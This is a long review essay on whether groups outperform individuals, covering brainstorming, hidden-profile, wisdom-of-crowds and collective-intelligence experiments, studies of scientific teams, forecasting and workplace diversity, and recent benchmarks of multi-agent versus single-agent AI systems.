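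In a nominal group, people work separately and researchers pool their ideas afterwards, counting duplicates only once. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, list 22 comparisons of nominal groups with groups that talked. The nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them. The other four comparisons, all using groups of two, found no difference.

Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments to find the cause of this process loss. They considered three possible causes: members might leave the work to others, fear criticism, or lose ideas while waiting for someone else to finish speaking.

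The first experiment tested whether people left the work to others. Forty-eight schoolboys had 15 minutes to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign workers. Some expected the researchers to assess their ideas individually, so that they could not leave the work to others, and the rest expected a joint assessment. Individual assessment raised output whether the boys worked together or apart. Even with individual assessment, groups that talked averaged 32 ideas, while nominal groups, whose members worked apart, averaged 84. Nominal groups also had more good ideas, mainly because they had more ideas overall. The average idea was about as original in both.

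In the second experiment, 36 students brainstormed alone. Output fell from about 47 ideas per topic to about 26 when they believed that judges were listening or that psychology classes would watch a recording, so fear of judgement can suppress ideas. If this fear also explained why groups produced fewer ideas, then making everyone expect judgement should have narrowed the gap between groups that talked and people who worked alone, because the groups would already have been afraid. A third experiment with 64 students found no significant narrowing.

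The last experiment directly tested the effect of waiting. Sixty students suggested ways to reduce unemployment in Germany. Some sat together, while others sat in separate rooms with a panel of lights that showed when another member of their group was speaking. Diehl and Stroebe told some of those in separate rooms to speak only when nobody else was speaking, and others to ignore the lights.

| Condition | Had to wait to speak? | Heard the others? | Ideas per four people |
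|---|---|---|---|
| Together in one room | yes | yes | 56 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, with earphones | yes | yes | 38 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, without earphones | yes | no | 46 |
| Separate rooms, ignoring the lights | no | no | 103 |
| Alone, without lights | no | no | 106 |

People who had to wait produced about half as many ideas as people who did not. Hearing the others made no significant difference, so the loss did not come from listening to them or from fear of what they would think. With only three groups in each condition, the smaller differences in the table are unreliable, but the gap between waiting and not waiting is much too large to be due to chance.

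People in the shared room talked for only 73% of the session, so the groups did not run out of time. Diehl and Stroebe suggested that short-term memory is the problem, because someone holding on to one idea has little room to develop the next. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx likewise proposed in *Production blocking and idea generation* that a delay before stating an idea interferes with thinking of more. In a later review, Stroebe and Diehl reported that even the best remedies had only raised group members to the level they would have reached alone. They thought people kept using group discussion because of an illusion that it works.

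These experiments count against making people share one channel, but they don't show that one person does better than several. A nominal group, whose members work alone and have their ideas pooled, may well produce more than one person with four times as long. In the first experiment, people working alone had stated over 90% of their ideas before the last few minutes, so an extra 45 minutes would probably have yielded few more. Diehl and Stroebe did not test one person with four times as long, and someone who came back to the question on four different days might do better than someone who worked for an hour without a break.

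### Facts that only one member knows

People who work apart can pool finished ideas afterwards, but some decisions require them to combine what they know before they choose. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) tried to explain why groups choosing a student president so often missed the better candidate when the facts favouring that candidate were scattered among the members.

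Such a task is called a hidden profile, because the best choice becomes clear only when members combine their facts. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives a small example. Each of three members knows two good things about candidate A and three about candidate B, so each prefers B. All three know the same facts about B, but each knows one fact about A that the others don't. Together they know four good things about A and only three about B.

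Discussion could reveal this, but Stasser and Titus argued that people mostly talk about information they already share and information that supports their existing preference. Shared facts have an advantage even if nobody is biased. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that only one member knows then comes up 30% of the time, while one that all three know comes up 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66% of the time. On average, the discussion would include about 2.0 points in favour of B, the worse candidate, and 1.6 in favour of A, even though the group has the evidence that A is better.

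The same arithmetic helps a group solve a puzzle, where only one member has to succeed, but hurts the group when members need to hear the facts that the fewest of them know.

People's beliefs about the task can reduce the problem. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, Stasser and Stewart (1992) gave groups of students a murder mystery with the clues divided among the members. They told some groups that the clues were enough to identify the murderer and told others that they were not. The groups that were told they had enough clues identified the murderer more often. Groups that think they are solving a problem, rather than giving an opinion, have a reason to keep looking for missing clues after most members agree.

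Differences in what people know can also help without careful planning. Collins reports in *Group decision making* that groups rely less than individuals on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. He suggests this may be because members remember different examples. For instance, a person whose neighbour was just burgled may overestimate the local crime rate, and someone from another street can correct that impression. But he warns that one person's belief can spread through a whole group.

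### Seeing other people's estimates

Averages of separate guesses are often accurate in the laboratory. In a 1924 experiment by Gordon, described by AI Impacts, people estimated the weight of objects. Group averages were more accurate than individual estimates, and larger groups did better than smaller ones. But people who see one another's guesses before settling on their own no longer meet Condorcet's condition of independence, and a belief can spread even when they see nothing of one another except a number.

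Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested how seeing other people's estimates affects a group's accuracy. They asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, factual questions about Switzerland, such as the length of its border with Italy. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between answers, some saw the group's average, some saw everybody's estimates and some saw neither. Students who saw the average or the individual estimates moved closer together and became more confident, but their collective estimate did not become more accurate.

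Page's identity implies that if a crowd's average stays the same while its guesses move closer together, the average individual squared error must fall by as much as the variance. The crowd's collective estimate is no more accurate, but its members' guesses are better on average. However, an outsider who sees 12 confident people agreeing may mistake their agreement for strong evidence.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that influence can also make the crowd more accurate. They recruited 1,360 people online and put them in groups of 40 to estimate quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar. In decentralised networks, everyone had the same number of neighbours and saw their neighbours' average guess. In centralised networks, one person was linked to everyone else, so all the others saw that person's guess. Members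 then revised their answers.

The decentralised groups became more accurate as their guesses moved closer together, because people whose first guesses were better tended to change them less. In the earlier example, three people guessed 60, 90 and 99, and the true value was 100. Suppose they see their average of 83, and those who revise their guesses move halfway towards it.

| Who revises | Guesses afterwards | New average |
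|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60, 90, 99 | 83 |
| Everybody | 71.5, 86.5, 91 | 83 |
| Everybody except the most accurate member | 71.5, 86.5, 99 | 85.7 |
| Everybody except the least accurate member | 60, 86.5, 91 | 79.2 |

When everybody revises equally, the average stays at 83, much as it did in Lorenz's experiment. The average becomes more accurate if the most accurate member is the stubborn one, and less accurate if the least accurate member is. In Becker's centralised networks, the person in the middle influenced the others so much that the group's accuracy depended on whether that person's guess pulled them towards the truth.

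The shape of the network does not fully explain why the two studies disagree. When Lorenz's students saw everybody's estimates, nobody was at the centre of the network, so by Becker's account their estimates should have improved too. Lorenz had only 12 groups of 12 people and may have missed a modest improvement. Stubborn people may also be more accurate on some kinds of question than on others. Someone who knows roughly how many sweets fit in a jar has a good reason to keep their estimate, but someone who won't change their estimate of an obscure statistic may be overconfident.

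### Is there a general group ability?

Some groups may be better than others at working together whatever the task. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists infer general intelligence from this pattern. In 2010 the organisational psychologist Anita Woolley and her colleagues looked for the same pattern in groups of two to five, with 699 people in total. The groups solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements and negotiated over limited resources.

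Woolley, in *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups*, reports that a single factor, which she and her colleagues called collective intelligence, accounted for over 40% of the variance in groups' scores across tasks. It was more closely related to how well members coordinated than to their average or highest intelligence. Groups also scored higher if their members were better at reading other people's thoughts and feelings, which Woolley calls social perceptiveness. Groups with more women tended to score higher too, which she attributes to women's higher average social perceptiveness.

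A factor that explains 40% of the variance may sound as if it predicts most of what a group can do. But if every pair of *k* tasks has a correlation of *r*, the first factor explains

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

of the total variance. With five tasks and a correlation of 0.3, that is 44%, yet a group's score on one task predicts only 9% of the variance in its score on another. With no correlation at all, the figure would still be 20%, because the factor can always account for one of the five tasks.

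Credé and Howardson (2017) made a related objection in *The structure of group task performance*. They reanalysed the published data and concluded that the factor explained little of the variation in many of the tasks. They also pointed out that these correlations could arise if some groups made little effort on any task, because those groups would score badly throughout even if they were no less able to work together.

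Bates and Gupta (2017) accepted that groups differ in ability but attributed this mostly to the intelligence of their individual members. In *Smart groups of smart people*, they describe three studies with 312 people in which individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. They found no support for the claims that groups do better with more women or with more equal turn-taking.

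In *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (2021), Riedl, Kim and colleagues answered the critics with a much larger data set of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups from 22 studies. They found a robust general factor that predicted how well groups did on tasks outside the test. How members worked together predicted the factor better than their individual skill did. With this much data, it is hard to dismiss the factor as a quirk of a few samples. But Woolley was one of the researchers, so a replication by a separate team would be stronger evidence, particularly on the role of individual intelligence.

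Even a robust factor would not show that groups outdo individuals, because it measures differences between groups. A group could rank above most others on every task and still do worse than its best member on each. The factor is more useful for studying what separates good groups from bad ones. Woolley argues that good groups put in more effort, choose better strategies for the task, and give each job to the member who can do it best.

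### A moderate amount of diversity

Woolley also describes research on whether groups benefit from cognitive diversity. Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) used a questionnaire to measure people's cognitive style, or how they usually take in and process information. Some people think mainly in words, while others picture objects in vivid detail, as many artists do, or picture how things fit together in space, as many scientists do. People who are above average at one kind of picturing tend to be below average at the other, so a group that needs both usually has to get them from different members.

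Groups with a moderate mixture of thinking styles had the highest collective intelligence. Those with too little variety lacked some of the abilities the tasks required. In related research, Aggarwal and Woolley (2018) found that very diverse groups had difficulty agreeing on a strategy because members with different styles approached the task differently. For example, someone who thinks in words might write a long plan that a colleague who thinks in diagrams finds hard to follow.

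Hong and Page's model leaves out the effort of translating between perspectives, because its agents share one perspective and can immediately use one another's findings. People who represent a problem differently have to make that effort, and at some point it outweighs what another perspective contributes. Woolley suggests that teams could move that point by learning one another's strengths and matching people to roles.

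### Short tasks among strangers

Most of these experiments lasted minutes or hours and used students who had never worked together. That makes it easier to find causes. Diehl and Stroebe randomly assigned people to wait or not to wait, so they could show that waiting reduced output. In a company, teams that hold long meetings may differ from other teams in many other ways, which makes it harder to tell whether the meetings affect their output.

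The same conditions make it hard to test two of the main arguments for groups. Students from one psychology course have had similar training, so their group draws on a narrow range of experience. Stasser and Titus had to create differences in knowledge by giving group members different sheets of facts. Fifteen minutes is also too short for anyone to become a specialist, so these experiments cannot measure the gain from practice that Adam Smith saw among nail-makers.

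Whether members already know each other can also affect how well a group does. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, gave a murder mystery to groups of strangers and to groups in which at least two members knew each other. The strangers were the most likely to identify the culprit when everyone had the same clues. When each member had clues nobody else had, the groups with members who knew each other did best. Strangers tended to add up their individual opinions, while people who knew each other tended to pool their information.

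The failures on hidden profiles may therefore be worse among strangers than in established teams. AI Impacts describes a similar difference in a 2015 study by McHaney and colleagues on detecting lies. Groups whose members had worked together before outperformed newly formed groups, which earlier research had found did no better than individuals.

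## Studies of science, forecasting and workplace teams

Scientists who publish together have often worked together for years and trained in different fields, so studies of their teams can cover what short experiments with students miss. But the people running these studies usually cannot control who joins which team.

### Teams take over science

In 2007, Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi published an analysis of 19.9 million research articles and 2.1 million US patents. They counted any work with more than one listed author as teamwork. Over 45 years, the average number of authors on a science or engineering paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5. Teams wrote 17.5% of social science papers in 1955 and 51.5% in 2000. Even in mathematics, which needs little equipment, the share written by teams rose from 19% to 57%. In the arts and humanities, however, single authors still wrote over 90% of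 papers.

In science and engineering, the average team paper received 1.7 times as many citations as the average solo paper in 1955, and 2.1 times as many by 2000. Leaving out authors' citations of their own work lowered these ratios by only 5% to 10%. In the 1950s, the most cited papers were more likely to come from scientists working alone, but by 2000 a team paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to receive at least 1,000 citations.

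These figures count citations per paper, but a team's paper takes more people to write. In the 1990s, papers with two authors received 1.74 times as many citations as solo papers, while two scientists who each wrote a solo paper would together have received twice as many as one. A pair therefore gets more citations for its time only if each partner spends less than 87% of the time a solo paper takes. Publication records do not show how long anyone worked, so it is unclear from them whether teams made better use of scientists' time.

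### The burden of knowledge

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, Jones (2009) attributes the growth of teams to the accumulation of knowledge, which leaves each generation with more to learn before it can add anything new. People can study for longer or learn a narrower field, and narrower experts need to work together. In a 2005 version of the paper, Jones derived six predictions from this model and found evidence for each in data on individual inventors.

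Suppose that designing a medical device requires knowledge of four subjects and that an inventor has 12 years for training. If each subject takes three years to learn, the inventor can learn all four. If that rises to six years, the inventor can learn only two and needs a partner for the others. Learning all four would then take 24 years and leave much less time for inventing.

In Jones's account, teams make up for a decline in what each member can do alone, compared with inventors of earlier generations. He expects this decline to slow economic growth. His argument also depends on a limit to how much one person can learn in the time available.

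An online essay, *Against the burden of knowledge*, objects that a new theory can make old knowledge unnecessary. For example, the astronomers who replaced the circular orbits in Copernicus's model with ellipses did not need the elaborate Ptolemaic system that preceded it. Such changes do reduce how much scientists must learn, but they would have to be frequent to offset the steady growth of other knowledge. The essay's examples are among the great upheavals in the history of science, which are rare.

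Besides Jones's explanation, cheaper communication and changes in who gets listed as an author might also explain some of the growth in teams. Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi thought the rising cost of equipment could not explain why teams grew almost as fast in mathematics and economics as in laboratory science.

### Do small teams have the newer ideas?

A paper can earn many citations by improving on a well-known idea or by replacing it. The disruption index tries to tell these apart by looking at what later papers cite. Let *F* be the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references, *B* the number that cite both, and *R* the number that cite only its references. The index is

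*D* = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*),

which runs from −1 to +1. If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite it together with its references and 20 cite only the references, *D* is 0.4. The idea is that people stop citing older work once something has displaced it.

Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, applied the disruption index to about 42 million articles, as well as to patents and software projects. As teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption fell by 70% for articles, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but their papers were 72% more likely to be in the top 5% for disruption. Small teams also built on older and less popular work, and their own work tended to gain recognition later.

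One of their results qualifies the claim that groups combine more varied experience. Teams with broader membership made more surprising combinations of distant fields, but only up to eight or ten members. Beyond that size the effect reversed, and the largest teams scored below solo authors. Wu and colleagues infer that distant ideas are more likely to be combined in a paper when a few people have experience of both than when the experience is spread across many.

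Wu and colleagues tested whether small teams are more disruptive simply because original people prefer to work in them. They compared papers that the same scientist had written in teams of different sizes, allowing for subject matter, and nearly two-thirds of the effect remained. But small teams with grants from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones, so small size was not enough by itself. According to *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019), the published version (*Nature*, 2019) attributes the difference between small and large teams to their tolerance of risk.

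Critics have focused on the index. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, point out that larger teams cite more references, and that a longer list automatically lowers a paper's score. If each reference has a 2% chance of also being cited by any later paper that cites the new one, then about 18 of every 100 papers citing a paper with ten references will also cite at least one of those references. With 40 references, about 55 will. The paper with ten references looks disruptive and the one with 40 looks developmental, even if both affected their field in the same way.

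Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were about as short as those in solo-authored papers. Measured disruption then rose with team size. They do not call this result causal, because deleting references also changes which earlier works are used to calculate the disruption index.

They also built a new index, which compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the scores. On this measure, disruption rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. They tested both indexes on six collections of acclaimed papers, including Nobel Prize winners. Given an acclaimed paper and an ordinary one picked at random, the new index ranks the acclaimed paper higher 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the collection. The old index does so 26% to 79% of the time.

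Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), one of whom was among the original researchers, replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. They show that the new index can hardly ever classify a famous paper as developmental. If 1,000 later papers cite the famous paper and only 100 have ever cited a particular one of its references, at most 100 can cite both, so the score against that reference is at least (900 − 100) / 1,000 = 0.8. A typical reference list contains many such little-cited works, which raise the paper's average score.

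Lin and colleagues give the example of a prize-winning 1995 paper that reported making a Bose–Einstein condensate, an exotic state of matter, from sodium atoms. Another team had just made one from rubidium. The sodium paper scores −0.55 on the old index and +0.61 on the new one. Of the 107 Nobel papers that the old index classifies as developmental, the new one classifies 106 as disruptive.

This weakens both of Huang and Xie's uses of the new index. Prize-winning papers usually have far more citations than most of their references, so they would score highly whether they had displaced earlier work or extended it. Team papers also attract more citations than solo papers, and the new index may rise with team size partly for that reason.

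The old index works better when Lin and colleagues compare only papers with the same number of references. Teams were still more likely than solo authors to write papers in the most developmental 5%, especially teams of ten or more. This supports the claim that large teams develop existing ideas, but does not test the claim that small teams disrupt more. Huang and Xie cite work by Petersen and colleagues (2025) in which the link between small teams and disruption largely disappeared after adjusting for the numbers of references and citations. Whether small teams disrupt more is therefore still an open question.

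### Who joins which team

Even with a perfect index, selection would be a problem, because scientists choose their collaborators and the best scientists have the most choice. Jones, Wuchty and Uzzi (2008), in *Multi-university research teams*, analysed 4.2 million papers and found that collaborations between universities had the most impact when they included a top-tier university. Such a paper may do well because its authors combined their knowledge, or because some of them would have done well anyway. Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist, which controls for that scientist's talent but not for the talent of their co-authors.

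Larger teams also tend to have more money. A laboratory with a large grant can hire more people and buy better instruments, but a database of papers records the people and not the instruments. It also omits projects that failed before anything was published. A team that falls out in its second year may publish nothing, and so may a lone researcher who gives up, so nobody can tell from published papers which happens more often.

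### Forecasters assigned at random

Random assignment removes most of these difficulties, and the Good Judgment Project used it on people forecasting real events. A US intelligence research agency sponsored a tournament in which five university groups competed to predict world politics, and the project won. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiments the project ran on its own forecasters during the first two years, from 2011 to 2013.

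Participants gave probabilities for 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a certain date, and could revise them until each question closed. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned people to forecast alone, to forecast alone but see the distribution of other people's forecasts, or to work in teams of up to 25 who talked on a website. They also gave some people about 45 minutes of training in probability, which covered errors such as overconfidence. For the second year, they put the 60 best forecasters, about the top 2%, whom they called superforecasters, into five elite teams.

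The Brier score measures a forecaster's error, from 0 (perfect) to 2 (certain and wrong), by adding up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened for each possible outcome. A forecast of 90% scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 if the event occurs, and 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 if it does not. The table gives average scores in the second year for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
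|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, working in a team cut error by 18% for untrained forecasters and 22% for trained ones. Training cut error by 8% for people working alone and 13% for people in teams. Superforecasters' error was 32% lower than trained teams'. The effect of working in a team includes the effect of some instruction, because team members also learned how to explain their forecasts and criticise one another constructively.

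These are the members' own scores, so they show that discussion improved the average individual's forecasts, but not how much it improved the group's combined forecast. In the first year, people who saw only the distribution of other forecasts may have gained part of their advantage by moving towards the average, as Lorenz's students did. Team members did better still, and those who wrote more comments tended to be more accurate, so teammates probably also gained information from one another.

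Discussion could also spread mistakes. For one question, forecasters estimated the chance that government forces would be involved in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20% and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 1.31.

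It is harder to say how much of the superforecasters' lead came from selection. None of the top 60 were assigned to keep working alone, so the experiment cannot separate their ability from the benefit of having able teammates. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. Mellers and colleagues noticed that the superforecasters did not fall back towards the average in the second year, as they would have if they had reached the top by luck. But they joined elite teams at the same time, which may have hidden some decline.

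The project then used an algorithm to combine its forecasts. The algorithm gave forecasters different weights, discounted older forecasts and pushed the result towards 0% or 100%. Mellers and colleagues say it improved the forecasts further, but do not say by how much in this paper.

Moving the average forecast closer to 0% or 100% is most useful when forecasters know different things. Suppose two people start from even odds, and each has an independent clue that justifies 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone with both clues should say 84%, because the odds multiply to (7/3) × (7/3), or about 5.4 to 1. If both had the same clue, 70% would be right. The adjustment recovers some of the information lost when people report their conclusions without their evidence.

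Both ability and diversity thus contributed to the project's success. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) examined more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants and found that accuracy was associated with cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness, as well as with training and teamwork. The evidence for diversity is less direct. Team members benefited from sharing news and reasons, which was possible only because they had not all read the same things, but the researchers did not compare varied teams with uniform ones.

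### Diverse teams at work

Workplace research frequently compares diverse teams with uniform ones, and people often confuse this with comparing teams with individuals. Persuasion's *Diversity Won't Make Your Company More (Or Less) Productive* discusses a widely quoted finding from a Cloverpop study that diverse teams made better decisions than individuals 87% of the time. Quoted without mentioning individuals, the figure sounds like evidence for diversity, but uniform teams might have beaten individuals just as often.

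*The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) combined 2,638 results from 615 reports, found by searching in 13 languages. Nearly half of the results concerned management teams. The last column of the table gives an estimated range for 80% of the true correlations.

| Kind of diversity | Most common measures | Average correlation with performance | Range of 80% of correlations |
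|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | gender, age | 0.014 | −0.18 to 0.21 |
| Cognitive | level and subject of education | 0.020 | −0.17 to 0.21 |
| Job-related | length of service, job function | 0.042 | −0.15 to 0.23 |

All three averages are positive but tiny. The largest is for job-related diversity, and even there, a team with above-median diversity would have about a 51.3% chance of above-median performance, if both follow a bell curve. Each kind of diversity alone explains far less than 1% of the differences in performance between teams.

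The ranges are much wider than the averages, so diversity may help noticeably in some settings and do harm in others. Wallrich and colleagues looked for conditions that explain the difference. The correlation between diversity and performance was 0.058 for research and development teams and 0.020 for others, with a similar gap between creative and other outcomes. Cognitive and job-related diversity helped more on complex tasks. Diversity also had a more positive link with performance in countries where people are less accepting of unequal power, perhaps because junior members there find it easier to disagree. How long a team had existed and how closely its members depended on one another made little difference. None of the conditions the researchers had planned to test explained more than a few per cent of the variation.

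These results test Hong and Page's idea only weakly, because people's degrees and job titles reveal little about how they search for solutions. The meta-analysis still shows that managers should not expect much from mixing degrees or job titles alone.

A small average effect can also result from two large effects that cancel out. Different knowledge may help a team while divisions between its members hurt it. *It's about the process, not the product*, a meta-analysis covering 38,304 teams, found that demographic diversity was associated with more social categorisation, in which members sort one another into "us" and "them".

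The effects might also cancel out if performance rises with diversity up to a point and then falls, as Woolley's work on thinking styles suggests. A straight line through the data could then be almost flat. Researchers tested for a curve in only 33 of the 534 English-language reports, and properly checked that performance fell after its peak in only one of those. The tests in the other 32 could not distinguish a curve that falls from one that levels off.

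Researchers may also have left some results unpublished. Wallrich and colleagues found only about a third as many significant negative results for demographic diversity as they expected, so the true average effect may be even closer to zero, or negative.

Most of these studies also have the same problem as the publication data, because companies choose their staff. A thriving firm can recruit more widely than a struggling one, so diversity could result from success rather than cause it.

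Experiments are rarer, but Wallrich and colleagues describe one by Hoogendoorn and colleagues (2017) in which teams of students started real companies. Teams whose members differed more in cognitive ability outperformed the others, whatever their average ability. This result is much more encouraging than the meta-analysis's, though it concerns differences in ability rather than in method.

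## Experiments comparing one AI agent with several at equal cost

Researchers can avoid the selection problems of workplace studies by running the same AI model alone and in a team, on the same tasks and with the same tools. They can also control how much work the single agent and the team each do, whereas studies of people rarely measure this.

### Why the cost has to be equal

Several agents usually generate more text than one, and a single language model often gives better answers when it generates more text. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If it makes 11 independent attempts and gives the most common answer, it will be right about 75% of the time, by Condorcet's calculation. If a team of 11 agents debates each question and also scores 75%, it has gained nothing from debating, even though it scores 15 percentage points higher than a single attempt.

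In multi-agent debate, which Du and colleagues proposed in 2023, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. *More Agents Is All You Need*, by Li and colleagues (2024), left out the discussion and reported that accuracy rose as more agents answered separately and voted.

Later tests with matched budgets were less favourable to debate. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Smit and colleagues in which debate did not reliably beat self-consistency, in which one model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is used. Tran and Kiela cite Wang and colleagues (2024), who found that many elaborate strategies did no better than simple ones on the same budget.

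Researchers usually count self-consistency as a single-agent method because one model writes all the answers. But the attempts have separate memories and a vote combines them, so they also form a group, like the people who brainstormed in separate rooms. If debate fails to beat self-consistency, discussion has added little to voting, but the comparison hasn't tested whether one line of reasoning can beat several. That test requires a single agent that spends the whole budget on one line of reasoning. Both Kim and colleagues and Tran and Kiela set out to compare groups with such an agent.

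### Four kinds of team on six benchmarks

Kim and colleagues tested 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a benchmark and a way of organising agents. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All configurations for a given benchmark used the same tools and task instructions.

The researchers compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, three agents worked separately, and the system joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
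- In a centralised team, an orchestrator gave work to three agents, checked what they produced and combined it.
- In a decentralised team, three agents debated over three rounds until they reached a consensus.
- A hybrid team had an orchestrator but also let its agents send some messages directly to one another.

The table shows the single agent's average success rate on each benchmark and how that rate changed with the best and worst kinds of team.

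| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | centralised, +80.8% | independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts on websites) | 31.8% | decentralised, +9.2% | independent, −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks such as email) | 62.9% | decentralised, +5.6% | independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | independent, +1.7% | centralised, −19.2% |
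| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | hybrid, −2.1% | independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (making objects in Minecraft) | 56.8% | hybrid, −39.1% | independent, −70.0% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score. On financial analysis, for example, centralised teams succeeded 63.1% of the time, 28 percentage points more than the single agent, which is a relative increase of 80.8%.

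The average change across all the benchmarks and kinds of team was −0.3%, but this figure depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. It would be about −15% without the finance tasks and about +10% without the Minecraft tasks.

Independent teams did worst on five of the six benchmarks, but they joined their members' answers without a rule for choosing among them. If two agents find the right figure and a third finds a wrong one, a vote would select the right figure, whereas joining the outputs passes on all three. These results are therefore weak evidence about how independent agents would do if their answers went to a vote.

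### A merger and a stone wall

Kim and colleagues examined records of what the agents did on the two benchmarks with the most extreme results.

In a finance task about a merger, the single agent searched the web for news and found only surface information. It then searched company filings in little depth and spent its next five turns following one lead after another. In the centralised team, one agent studied news and regulation, another read the filings and a third assessed the effect on the company's operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. The task was decomposable because none of the three agents had to wait for the others.

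In one Minecraft experiment, the task was to make a wall from diorite, a type of stone. The single agent needed three turns: it looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite onto the crafting grid and made the wall. The centralised team split the task into three jobs. One agent researched the recipe, although looking it up was instantaneous. A second checked which materials were available, although every agent could already see them. The third made the wall, which was the only necessary job. The team spent the rest of its effort on messages.

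The finance team did better because its agents observed more evidence by dividing the search. The Minecraft team had no more evidence to find, and each step of its task depended on the one before. These are single examples, but they fit the results across both benchmarks.

Kim and colleagues also gave each benchmark a complexity score from 0 to 1. Financial analysis scored 0.407 and the Minecraft tasks 0.419, so complexity alone cannot explain why teams did so well on the first and so badly on the second. They suggest that teams start to do worse than a single agent at a score of about 0.40. However, the score is based in part on how much worse teams did on each benchmark, so the threshold partly restates the results it is meant to predict.

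### The 45% line

The study's data better support another threshold. Kim and colleagues concluded that extra agents tend to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of a benchmark's tasks. The reasoning is that if one agent already succeeds on 90% of tasks, a team can gain at most ten percentage points, while a misunderstanding between agents can cause the team to fail at any of the tasks.

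The individual results on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench mostly fit this pattern. The paper lists 18 pairings of a model with one of these benchmarks. In nine of them, the single agent scored below 45%, and the best of the four teams beat it every time. In eight, the single agent scored above 45%, and the best team beat it only once. The nine wins are weak evidence that teams do better, because the highest of four uncertain scores will often exceed a fifth by luck. The evidence that teams do worse against a strong single agent is stronger, because the best of four teams had the same chance of a lucky score in those eight pairings and still rarely won.

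The exact position of the line is much less certain. Kim and colleagues fitted a regression, a formula that predicts success from features of the model, the task and the team. In simplified form, the part that concerns the number of agents is

effect of adding agents = 0.040 − 0.236 × (single agent's score),

where the score is measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero at 0.040 / 0.236, or about 0.17 standard deviations above average, which corresponds to 45%. But the estimate of 0.040 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155. Over that range, the line could be anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it, even if the other number is exactly right.

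The 260 results also come from only six benchmarks, and results on the same benchmark tend to be similar. When the researchers allowed for this, the *p*-value of the −0.236 term rose from 0.004 to 0.105, above the usual limit of 0.05. They still describe saturation as their most robust finding, because the term for the single agent's score remained significant. But that term is positive, which means only that tasks that are easier for one agent are also easier for teams. Better evidence for saturation is that teams with more error-prone coordination did especially badly on tasks where a single agent did well, which remained significant (*p* = 0.03).

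Workbench is an exception to the rule. The single agent there succeeded on 62.9% of tasks, well above the threshold, but decentralised teams still did slightly better.

### Was the cost really equal?

The teams took many more turns than the single agent. Kim and colleagues call the difference coordination overhead.

| Organisation | Turns per task | Extra turns |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | – |
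| Independent team | 11.4 | 58% |
| Decentralised team | 26.1 | 263% |
| Centralised team | 27.7 | 285% |
| Hybrid team | 44.3 | 515% |

Coordination accounts for only part of these increases. Agents in an independent team never exchange messages, so their extra 58% is the work of three agents instead of one. The higher figures also include the work of communicating.

A formula fitted to these averages implies that the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents, reaching about 69 with six agents and 157 with ten. In a separate test with up to nine agents, teams built on the model Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while decentralised teams built on the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

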